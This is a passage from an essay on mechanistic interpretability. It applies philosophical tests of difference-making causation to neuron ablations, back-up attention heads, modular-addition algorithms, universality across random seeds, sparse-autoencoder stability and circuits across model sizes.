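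Moving a neuron's output to another layer comes closer to changing only its location. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain that a neuron adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector to the residual stream, the running total that later layers read. They found that this output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The same contribution can therefore have much the same effect when it comes from another layer, which supports insensitivity if other layers count as relevant alternatives. However, no input would make the neuron write to a different layer, so the result has no bearing on the version of the test that allows only alternatives a mechanism would produce.

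Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, asked instead how many activations a model could do without. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons (experts). When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

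Since so many activations can change with so little effect on the loss, the exact state of these neurons is unlikely to be a difference-making cause of most predictions. The evidence is indirect, because loss is an average over many tokens. A 2.9% rise could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere or from different answers on a few tokens, and only the second would count as a failed swap for a particular answer. Zeroing most of a layer may also create states that no input produces.

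Many neurons can still remain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to other models. The 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5% of its neurons on each token, or about 286,000. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also has an expert that is always on, which they left alone. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the rule used by Tigges and colleagues kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 8%. These counts cover the neurons needed for the whole prediction of a token, so they put no useful limit on how many neurons carry a single feature such as "French text".

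Work on circuits is more relevant. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and they used neurons to trace circuits. This may not hold for other kinds of network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that the main directions of variation in the activations of AlexNet, an early image classifier, gave better explanations than neurons did, because the representations were distributed.

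Suppose later layers respond to a feature if its score is at least 3, and on some input its score is 4. If one neuron supplies the whole score, silencing it removes both the feature and the effect. "This neuron is active" then passes the test along with the feature, because no other neuron can realize the feature. If 100 neurons supply 0.04 each, silencing any 25 of them still leaves a score of 3, so the effect still occurs. There are about 2.4 × 10²³ ways to choose those 25, so the feature has at least that many realizers, and no single neuron is a cause of the effect.

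This calculation assumes that the rest of the network behaves the same when some neurons stop firing. This assumption often fails for larger components.

### When other heads make up the loss

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, components that copy information from one token position to another. Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit that completes the sentences in which John gives something to Mary. Three heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. When the researchers removed these three, other heads, called back-up name movers, contributed more to the prediction.

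In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. In the intact model, the logit for the right name exceeded the logit for the wrong one by 2.57 on average. When they removed the three name movers, the margin fell only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known back-up heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

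McGrath and colleagues (2023) had found such self-repair in the language model Chinchilla 7B, whose layers compensated for one another, and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced part of self-repair to the step that rescales the residual stream before a component reads it, and another part to a sparse set of neurons that counteract a head's output and do so less when the head is removed. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

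A toy network illustrates a perfect back-up. Its main component computes p = x from an input x, its back-up computes b = ReLU(x − p), and its output is p + b. On an input of 1, the back-up outputs 0.

| What the experimenter removes | p | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The main component | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The back-up | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either component alone does not change the output, so the back-up looks like a component that never does anything. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that measurements of each component in the intact model, including the effect of removing it alone, cannot always distinguish a dormant back-up from an irrelevant component.

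Their method therefore removes each candidate head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows. Given a random pair of one known back-up and one other head, this ranking puts the back-up higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also found 16 other sets of three heads whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers. When they removed these sets instead, the success rate fell to 40%, which shows that the back-ups respond to the loss of this particular circuit rather than to damage in general.

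To check whether the back-ups supply the missing effect, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the back-ups at their outputs from the intact run. This reduced the margin by a further 0.57, to about 1.7. Most of the preference for the right name therefore remained without extra help from the known back-ups. Holding the eight heads that their own method ranked highest instead reduced the margin by 0.90, and holding eight random heads reduced it by 0.27, with a large spread.

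*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that self-repair for one of the name movers increased as the model was trained further on sentences of this kind. The paper suggests that the training may add back-up heads, but doesn't show it.

### Back-ups that were already at work

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that "back-up" components respond to the main component all the time, not only when it fails, and that removing it merely reveals this. They gave four language models true and false statements and asked for a verdict. In each model, they found that one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the core's signal gradually and measured how later components responded.

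They express the strength of the signal as a dose, λ. At λ = 1, the core has its normal activation for the statement. At λ = −1, it has the activation it takes on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and at 0 it lies halfway between. Within this range, a later component's contribution to the right verdict approximately follows

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are constants for that component and kind of statement. If γ is negative, the contribution rises as the core's signal falls, and Ahmad and colleagues call the component a counterweight. Of 81 components that the core could influence, 52 were counterweights, 16 moved in the same direction as the core, and 13 showed no reliable relation. After fitting each line at three doses, they tested it at two intermediate ones, where the median error was 9% of a component's range. They could partly predict the size of γ from the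 weights alone.

In the circuit for Mary and John, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the same kind of line, and all seven were counterweights. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the back-ups contributed more as more of the name movers were removed. Both results count against a back-up that switches on at a threshold. However, a straight line doesn't rule out a dormant back-up. In the toy network, the back-up contributes nothing while p is 1, and its contribution rises in a straight line as p falls to 0.

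Counterweights may also be only part of the explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing, one by one, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from the text. As more were removed, the back-up response grew, and heads that normally suppress copied words gradually stopped doing so. The researchers then removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected later heads. The suppressing heads suppressed less, as counterweights should, but the back-up heads hardly changed, so whatever triggers them must reach them at least partly by another route.

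Ahmad and colleagues' scale is useful for planning an absence test, because it shows that zero is not the same as no signal. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so that the halfway point is 4. An experimenter who sets the neuron to 0 gives it a dose of

λ = 2 × (4 − 0) / (2 − 6) = −2.

The neuron now signals "false" twice as strongly as it does on the false statement. If the verdict changes, the reason may be this exaggerated signal rather than the absence of a signal for "true". Copying the activation from the false partner gives a dose of exactly −1, which is the state the neuron takes on that statement.

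### Suzy and Billy

In the toy network, the main component produced the whole output in the intact run but fails the absence condition. McDonnell raises this problem for List and Menzies in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, using a standard example. Suzy and Billy want to break a window. Suzy throws the only rock, and the window breaks. If she hadn't thrown it, Billy, who is a very good shot, would have.

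Philosophers of causation agree that Suzy's throw broke the window, but her throw is not a difference-making cause, because Billy's would have broken the window anyway. "A child's throwing the rock" is a difference-making cause, because the window breaks if either child throws and stays whole if neither does. Since this holds whether Suzy's throw or Billy's realizes the child's throw, the relation is realization-insensitive, and the child's throw excludes Suzy's as a cause.

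List and Menzies set such cases of pre-emption aside, but that is hard to do with McDonnell's version, which has the same structure as the case of the pigeon that pecks at red. If crimson doesn't count as a cause because scarlet might have taken its place, Suzy's throw shouldn't count either, because Billy's would have taken its place. One could control for Billy's throw, as Woodward does for back-up causes, and then the window's breaking does depend on Suzy's. But by the same reasoning, one should rule out scarlet when removing crimson, and crimson would then be a cause of the peck.

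Following the rock step by step doesn't help either. Suzy's throw makes the difference to whether the rock passes a certain point on its way, and its passing that point makes the difference to whether the window breaks, because by then Billy has missed his chance. Each step passes the test, but the throw still fails it as a cause of the window breaking.

One reasonable reply is that the throws, like the two assassins' shots, are separate events, whereas a disk's being crimson is not a separate event from its being red. But then the two conditions alone are not enough to determine whether an alternative is another realizer or a second cause, so someone has to decide that beforehand. In the circuit for Mary and John, the decision depends on what M is.

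- M could be the residual stream's favouring "Mary" at the last position, whichever heads are responsible. The name movers and the back-ups add to the same total, so different mixtures of their contributions realize M. Since the margin stayed positive on average after the name movers were gone, M excludes them as a cause. But these heads write almost directly to the logits, which makes M so close to B that its success tells us little.
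- M could be the name movers' copying of "Mary". The back-ups don't realize this. They are a second cause in waiting, and because they step in, M fails the absence condition.
- M could be the model's earlier representation of John as the name that the sentence repeats. If the name movers and the back-ups both rely on it, they are two routes from one cause to the answer. It is as if an older child had told both Suzy and Billy to break the window. Without the order, neither would throw.

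The last choice is the most informative because it could fail the test and does not already contain the answer. To test it, an experimenter would change the representation of the repeated name and let both groups of heads respond. Gong and colleagues held the back-ups fixed, which instead measures how much the name movers matter when nothing replaces them.

### Causes that a single removal misses

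Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains how such cases can mislead experimenters who remove one component at a time. If two neurons are active and each suffices for an effect, removing either one changes nothing, so the experimenter may conclude that neither matters. Mueller thinks pre-emption is easier to handle, because the experimenter can find and remove the main component, then look for the back-up. This works only if the back-up makes up for only part of the loss. In GPT-2 Small, removing the name movers causes a loss of 0.28, which is enough to notice. In the toy network, removing the main component causes no loss, so the experimenter would never start looking for the back-up.

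Testing every combination would catch all such cases, but the number of combinations grows fast. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Mueller recommends adding a second kind of intervention that activates a component on an input where it would normally be inactive. In the toy network, an input of 0 gives an output of 0. Setting either component to 1 raises the output to 1, so this method finds both without testing them in combination. It tests something like the presence condition, while removal tests the absence condition.

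An experimenter can also miss a cause by looking only at the final answer. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, earlier researchers had traced how the model continues a numbered list. Their circuit contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing that led to it, because they had kept only parts that affected the answer. Mueller instead treated that feature's activity as the effect, and found a chain from detectors of particular numbers to detectors of lists of numbers and then of increasing sequences. A low-level feature can thus pass the test for the next step but fail it for the answer, much as Suzy's throw passes for the rock's path but fails for the window.

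However, cases that arise only because of a back-up may be rarer than the examples suggest. Mueller notes that components in a network usually add to one another's effects, so each has some measurable effect. Mueller also notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model.

### Other token positions

A feature can also appear at different token positions. A language model represents the plural subject at the second word of "The keys near the cabinet" and at the fourth word of "Yesterday the old keys near the cabinet". Whether the feature's effect survives this change depends on how later attention heads locate it. A head that attends to the subject of the sentence will find "keys" in both, and so will a head that always attends three words back from "cabinet". The second head will miss "keys" in "The keys near the old cabinet", where the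 distance is four words, so distinguishing the two heads requires changing the distance.

Most methods for finding circuits treat a component as equally relevant at every position. Haklay and colleagues (2025), in *Position-Aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, score components separately by position. Since sentences differ in length, they compare spans of tokens that play the same role, such as the subject. Their circuits gave a better trade-off between size and faithfulness to the full model. The method doesn't swap realizers, so it passes no version of the test. But the spans supply a sensible list of alternatives, since "at the second word" is too specific for most purposes, as crimson is for the pigeon, and "somewhere in the sentence" is too general.

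In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) changed positions directly. They gave models from the Pythia and LLaMA families short texts that paired people with places, then asked who lived where. The models appeared to attach matching vector labels to each person and the corresponding place. When Feng and Steinhardt exchanged these labels, the models paired people with the wrong places, so the labels met the absence condition. When they exchanged the positions of the stored activations and left the labels alone, the models still mostly gave the right pairs.

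The relation between the label and the answer is therefore realization-insensitive under the closest-alternative version of the test. At the token positions tested, it also comes close to passing the version that considers every relevant alternative. The version that considers only alternatives a mechanism would produce requires a further assumption, because nothing in the model would have changed the activations by itself, although a writer who worded the text differently would have changed them.

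A token's position in a text differs from an item's place in a list, because adding a few words at the start of the text moves every token but leaves the third item third. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models use an item's place in the list to retrieve it. For example, a model that is given several statements like "Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie may work out which statement in the list contains "pie" and retrieve the name from that place. In longer lists, this method became unreliable for items in the middle, and the models supplemented it with two others, one that finds the name through the word "pie" and one that points directly to the name. Across nine models and ten tasks, a combination of the three methods predicted the models' output with 95% agreement.

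The representation of an item's place can thus pass the presence condition in a short list, but it fails in the middle of a long one, where the same represented place leads to different names on different occasions. All three methods usually select the same name, so an experimenter who disabled one of them might see no change, as with Suzy and Billy. To avoid this problem, Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose pairs of texts for which each method would give a different name after an interchange intervention, so the model's answer showed which method had determined it.

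## Networks trained from different random seeds

When researchers use the same algorithm or feature to explain networks trained from different random seeds, the realizer N is a network's full set of weights, and M is a property such as "the network uses algorithm A" or "the network has feature F".

### When the algorithm already contains the answer

Suppose M is a network's use of a correct algorithm for addition, and B is its answering 5 + 4 with 9. M meets the presence condition almost by definition, because a network that gave any other answer would not be carrying out the algorithm properly. No experiment could show otherwise, so we learn almost nothing from this half of the test.

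The test's result depends on the absence condition, which in turn depends on which networks replace the actual one. If the experimenter scrambles the weights, the replacement can't add, so the algorithm passes, but so does any other description of a working network. If the replacement is a second network trained to the same accuracy, it still answers 9, and algorithm A fails if even one such network gets that answer without using A. Training is then a backup cause, like Billy with his rock, because it would have produced the right answer some other way.

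A correct algorithm does not determine every effect one could test. Two networks that never make a mistake may still differ in which wrong answer gets the second-highest score, which inputs they get wrong when noise disturbs their activations, and how they respond when someone removes a part. Both conditions can fail for effects like these.

### Adding on a circle

The best-studied case is modular addition, in which only the remainder counts. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, appeared to do this. It used trigonometry. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the steps are:

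1. Place the numbers 0 to 6 around a circle at equal steps of 360°/7, or about 51.4°. Then 5 lies at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°.
2. Add the two angles. The sum is 462.9°, which is the same direction as 102.9°, or two steps.
3. Score each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The score is highest, at 1, for the number 2.

For inputs a and b and modulus n, the score of a candidate c is cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n). The frequency f is the whole number of times the numbers wind around the circle as one counts from 0 to n. When n is a prime number such as 7, any frequency gives the right answer the top score, but the scores of the wrong answers depend on the frequency. The table shows the scores for 5 + 4, including the totals for networks that add the scores from two frequencies.

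| Candidate answer | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 3 | 1 and 2 together | 1 and 3 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.28 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | 0.40 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads by only 0.38, so a little noise could change the result. Adding either of the other frequencies widens the lead to 1.60.

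Suppose one network uses frequencies 1 and 2 and another uses 1 and 3. Both answer 2, so using frequencies 1 and 2 in particular is not a difference-making cause of the answer. The verdict reverses if the effect is instead that answers 1 and 3 tie for second place. Both networks add angles on circles, but only the first has this effect, so "adds angles on circles" fails the presence condition. "Uses frequencies 1 and 2" passes both conditions if the alternatives are the other two pairs of frequencies, since frequencies 2 and 3 together put answers 5 and 6 in second place.

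### What a new seed changes

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended this explanation to a wider class of tasks, such as finding which of the 120 shuffles of five objects has the same result as two given shuffles done in sequence. A representation assigns a matrix to each shuffle, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one shuffle after the other. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each candidate shuffle by a quantity that is largest when its matrix equals the product. Modular addition is the special case in which the matrices are rotations.

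Chughtai and colleagues trained two kinds of network on seven tasks of this sort, with four seeds each, and concluded that every network used this algorithm. But the same shuffles have several representations, just as modular addition has several frequencies, and which ones a network learned depended on the seed. In 50 further runs on the five-object task, most networks learned two representations and some learned more. None learned the one with six-dimensional matrices. They describe this as evidence for weak universality, meaning that networks share underlying principles, and against strong universality, meaning that networks share particular features and circuits.

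They also removed parts of one network's activity. Removing the part that matched the product of the matrices in its main representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 expected from guessing at random among 120 answers. Removing activity that the algorithm did not predict did not raise the loss. This is good evidence that the represented product meets the absence condition within that network, but it doesn't show what a network without this algorithm would have done.

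Such a network exists early in training, because these networks usually memorize the training examples long before they can answer new ones correctly. This delayed improvement is known as grokking. If a memorizing network counts as an alternative, the algorithm fails the absence condition for any pair of inputs in the training data, because the memorizing network answers that pair correctly without the algorithm. It is therefore better to define B as the correct answer to a pair outside the training data.

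One retrained network is a poor guide to the alternatives. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that, in networks with about 12,000 weights, changing the order in which the computer added numbers, or the device it ran on, could change whether a particular seed ever generalized, but had no detectable effect on the average rate of generalization. If such a tiny change counts as the closest alternative, the test's verdict on a single network may depend on rounding errors. The share of seeds that generalize is much more stable, and so more useful to report.

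### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, challenged the idea that networks always learn to add angles. They called that method the Clock and described another, the Pizza, in networks whose attention was fixed to weight every position equally. The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then averages the two input points, which usually gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the network can determine the sum from the line.

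The average lies close to the centre when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other, and the line is then hard to identify. On a twelve-hour clock face, 1 and 7 average to the exact centre. So do 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The score of a candidate is the Clock's score multiplied by

|cos(πf(a − b)/n)|,

which shrinks as the inputs move apart on the circle. Take frequency 1 and modulus 7 again. Both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2, and with the Clock the right answer leads by 0.38 in each case. With the Pizza it leads by 0.34 for 5 + 4 but by only 0.08 for 6 + 3.

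Networks that get every sum right can still respond differently when their internal representations are changed. Zhong and colleagues measured this in two networks, Pizza and Clock, that both had perfect scores on addition modulo 59. When they reduced the input representations to three circles, each with its own frequency, the Clock network still got 100% of sums right, but the Pizza network got 91.4%. With only one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8%, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the inputs, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

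Zhong and colleagues varied the width of their networks and how much of the normal attention the networks kept, and found a fairly sharp boundary between the Clock and the Pizza. Far from the boundary, nearly all seeds gave the same method. The Clock still doesn't qualify as a cause of correct sums. If every nearby network uses the Clock, the absence condition requires us to consider the closest networks that don't, and these include Pizza networks that add perfectly.

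Some networks fit neither description. Among the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on held-out sums, only 34% met Zhong and colleagues' strict standard for arranging the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves.

### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of the same algorithm. They liken the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders. For example, if a whole number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it is 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. If it also leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it is 3, 8 or 13, so it must be 8.

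A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by, but the table for 5 + 4 shows how a network could do something similar. Frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6. Only 2 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets, and argue that networks of both kinds work by combining these sets, however they compute them.

They also prove that a few frequencies are enough. If a network adds up m frequencies chosen at random, the right answer leads every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

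m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

Six frequencies are enough when the modulus n is 59, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.95, and eleven are enough when the modulus is a thousand times as large. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, except in single-layer networks without learned input representations, which use every available frequency.

McCracken and colleagues tested this account across seeds, depths and moduli. They replaced neurons' responses with fitted sine waves, and in most settings the networks kept their perfect accuracy. This replacement is close to a realizer swap because it keeps the pattern that matters on this account and discards the rest of each neuron's response. In the later layers of transformers, fitting the responses required additional waves that depend on the sum of the inputs.

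In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues released. They grouped the neurons by frequency and plotted each group's combined response to every pair of inputs. The supposed Clock produced a filled disc almost identical to the Pizza's, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. They found the same pattern in hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the Clock that Zhong and colleagues described does not occur naturally. A network that received its two inputs separately learned a doughnut-shaped surface instead, and the disc is a flattened version of it.

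Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different mechanisms remains an open question. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, published in July 2026, still treats them as different, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the pattern across studies more cautiously, as a two-dimensional circular structure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that activity depends on the difference between the inputs in both kinds of network, which weakens the original contrast. But Zhong and colleagues' two networks responded differently when reduced to a few circles, and a shared shape in the first layer doesn't explain why.

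The test depends more on which description matches the effect than on which one deserves the name "algorithm". If B is the correct sum, "uses the Clock" and "uses the Pizza" are both too specific, as crimson is in the pigeon example, because a network of the other kind would have given the same answer. The abstract algorithm passes if no network among the alternatives adds correctly without it, so the networks to check are those whose numbers lie along lines and curves. Some of these may still fit the account given by McCracken and colleagues, who examined neurons' responses rather than the arrangement of the inputs. If B is instead a loss of accuracy on inputs that lie far apart, the more specific description may be the cause.

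M is too abstract if it contains only the answer, as "computes the sum somehow" does. The approximate-coset description avoids this because it has consequences that could have turned out false, such as the sine waves in individual neurons. A table of memorized answers would not have these consequences.

### A hundred networks, half of them understood

There was a similar dispute about the shuffling task. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used the same set-up as Chughtai and colleagues but found no matrix multiplication. Instead, neurons encoded facts such as whether the combined shuffle moves a particular object to a particular place, and the network favoured the candidate that agreed with the most of these facts.

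In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-object task to see whether a more detailed account could combine the two. They judged an account by whether it could help prove that a network was accurate. For the proof, they built an idealized network that followed the account exactly, calculated the right answer's lead over the other answers, and checked whether the real network was close enough to the ideal one to keep that lead. The proof is useful only if it takes less computation than trying every input.

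All 100 networks were almost perfectly accurate and showed the patterns that both earlier papers had reported in individual neurons. Wu and colleagues could prove nothing about any of them from the account based on cosets alone. Using the combined account, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but often nothing for the rest. A proof can fail for a network that follows the account if the method of proof is too crude, but by inspecting the weights, they found that 45 of the networks did depart from it. The detailed algorithm therefore fails the absence condition for correct answers, since many networks succeed without following it.

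The 2023 paper had supported its account with a series of interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that account could not be true, and the results still seemed to support it. A result that contradicts an algorithm's prediction is strong evidence against the algorithm, but a matching result is weaker evidence for it, because a different algorithm may predict the same change.

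### Neurons that recur in language models

Nobody has worked out the complete algorithm that a language model runs, so researchers have mostly compared parts of networks. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) distinguish several things that two networks might share: their outputs, the steps by which they compute them, the information they represent, and the individual components that carry out the computation. They studied whether GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds share individual components.

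For each neuron in one model, the researchers found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most closely with it over 100 million tokens. Some high correlations arise by chance among thousands of candidates, so they subtracted the best correlation with a randomly rotated version of the other model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if the average difference exceeded 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (about 1.3%) qualified, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 Small.

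Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found that 5.71% of neurons in GPT-2 Small were universal late in training. The share depends heavily on the threshold, rising to 11.33% at 0.4 and falling to 2.41% at 0.6. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the subtracted baseline correlation is not fixed across model sizes, so the subtraction may explain part of the difference in this share between models.

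Nandan and colleagues then found that switching off the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off the others changed them very little. If this means a model can lose about 94% of its neurons with little effect, it is surprising enough to need replication. Switching off a whole class of neurons tests their combined importance, but does not show that any one of them causes any particular answer.

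Features may recur across seeds even when few individual neurons do. A second network may compute the same score, such as the one for French text, from a different mixture of neurons. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports results consistent with this, in models ranging from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70M. Features from different seeds lined up only after a rotation of the activation space. If these results hold, the same feature has a different realizer in each network, so a claim about the feature can hold across seeds, unlike a claim about its direction.

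A rotation can turn any two perpendicular directions into any other two, so using one to match two features across networks proves nothing. As with the flexible maps discussed earlier, the match is evidence only if the rotation also matches features that the experimenter did not use to find it.

The same question applies to larger components, such as circuits. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) examines whether two teams that train the same language model on the same data get the same attention heads. Using the example of a model trained on data about a disease, it warns against treating a circuit from one such model as an account of the disease before showing that other seeds produce the same circuit.

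### When the instrument varies

Many studies look for features with a sparse autoencoder rather than by comparing neurons. From a layer's activations h, its encoder computes a long list of feature strengths,

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),

where σ is a function that leaves most of the strengths at zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the few that remain:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping z sparse, through a penalty or by allowing only a fixed number of features to be active at once. Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction in activation space, and researchers inspect the texts that activate the feature to work out what it represents.

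The autoencoder has its own random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only this seed and kept the language model and the data the same. They matched the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. On Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. On the smaller Pythia-160M, they shared 42%. Even when nine autoencoders were compared on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

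Only the experimenter's way of dividing up the activations changed here. The language model's weights and activations stayed the same, so no realizer changed, and these results are not evidence about multiple realization in the model. If autoencoders trained on two different networks had a 30% overlap, the mismatch might likewise come from the autoencoders rather than from the networks having mostly different features.

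In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller number in almost none. Paulo and Belrose had found that overlap falls as autoencoders get larger, so figures from different set-ups are hard to compare.

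The unstable features had little effect. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable features, because they were active less often, and still did much less damage to the model's predictions. Surface details such as punctuation or word fragments triggered most of the unstable features. But together these features covered much the same region of activation space in every run.

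In three dimensions, for example, one autoencoder might use the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Each set consists of three perpendicular directions and can describe any point in the space. But the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3, so by the usual standard the autoencoders share no features. Testing single directions for causal influence could therefore give different results for the two autoencoders. Removing the whole three-dimensional space would have the same effect with either, which makes the space a better candidate for M when its individual directions are unstable.

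More training data slowly increases the overlap between autoencoders' features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. The autoencoders trained on less data already preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens, so similar performance is weak evidence that two autoencoders have found the same features.

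Separating the effects of the network's seed from those of the autoencoder's seed requires changing both. *PhysSAE* (2026) does this for networks that solve physics equations, training three autoencoders on each network. The features agreed poorly between autoencoders, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.35 after matching. But a measure of how narrowly causal influence is localized remained stable when the network's seed changed.

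The same design would work for language models. Directions in two separately trained models are not directly comparable, so one would match features by the texts that activate them, both within each model and between models. Suppose two autoencoders trained on the same model share 42% of their features by this measure, and two trained on models with different seeds share 40%. Then changing the model lowers the overlap by only two percentage points, and most of the apparent disagreement between models also occurs between autoencoders trained on the same model.

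## Models of different sizes and architectures

Two networks that differ only in their random seeds have the same number of neurons and heads, arranged in the same way. A larger model has more of both, and a model with another architecture may have no attention heads. A claim about particular heads in one model therefore can't be carried over directly to the other, so researchers have to compare what the parts do. Larger models are also more capable, so the effect may change along with the realizer of the cause.

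### One algorithm, different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of the Pythia models, which share an architecture and a training set. They measured behaviour in models with 70 million to 12 billion weights and traced circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. They used four tasks: completing the sentences in which John gives something to Mary, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, giving a year later than one already mentioned, and matching a verb to its subject. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

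All the models except the smallest reached about the same performance on each task. Even within one model, the heads responsible changed during training. In Pythia-160M, one head started copying the right name after 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at 30 billion, but other heads took over and the model's performance did not fall. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

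The algorithm for the Mary and John sentences changed much less. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, it had three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Other heads use this to turn the name movers' attention away from "John".
3. The name movers copy "Mary", while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

Tigges and colleagues scored each step by comparing the damage from removing its heads with the damage from removing every head that could have supplied the same input. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, at every size and throughout training once the circuit had formed. Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads, which are one of the two kinds that carry out the first step in the other models.

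"This head copies the name" is therefore too specific to be the cause of the right answer, since the same model later gave that answer without it. "The model follows these three steps" is a much better candidate, at least within this model family and for this simple task. It may still be too specific if GPT-2 counts as an alternative, because copy-suppression heads lower the score of the right name in GPT-2 and of the wrong one in Pythia, yet both models complete the sentences correctly. A description that fits both models is closer to "finds the repeated name and copies the other one".

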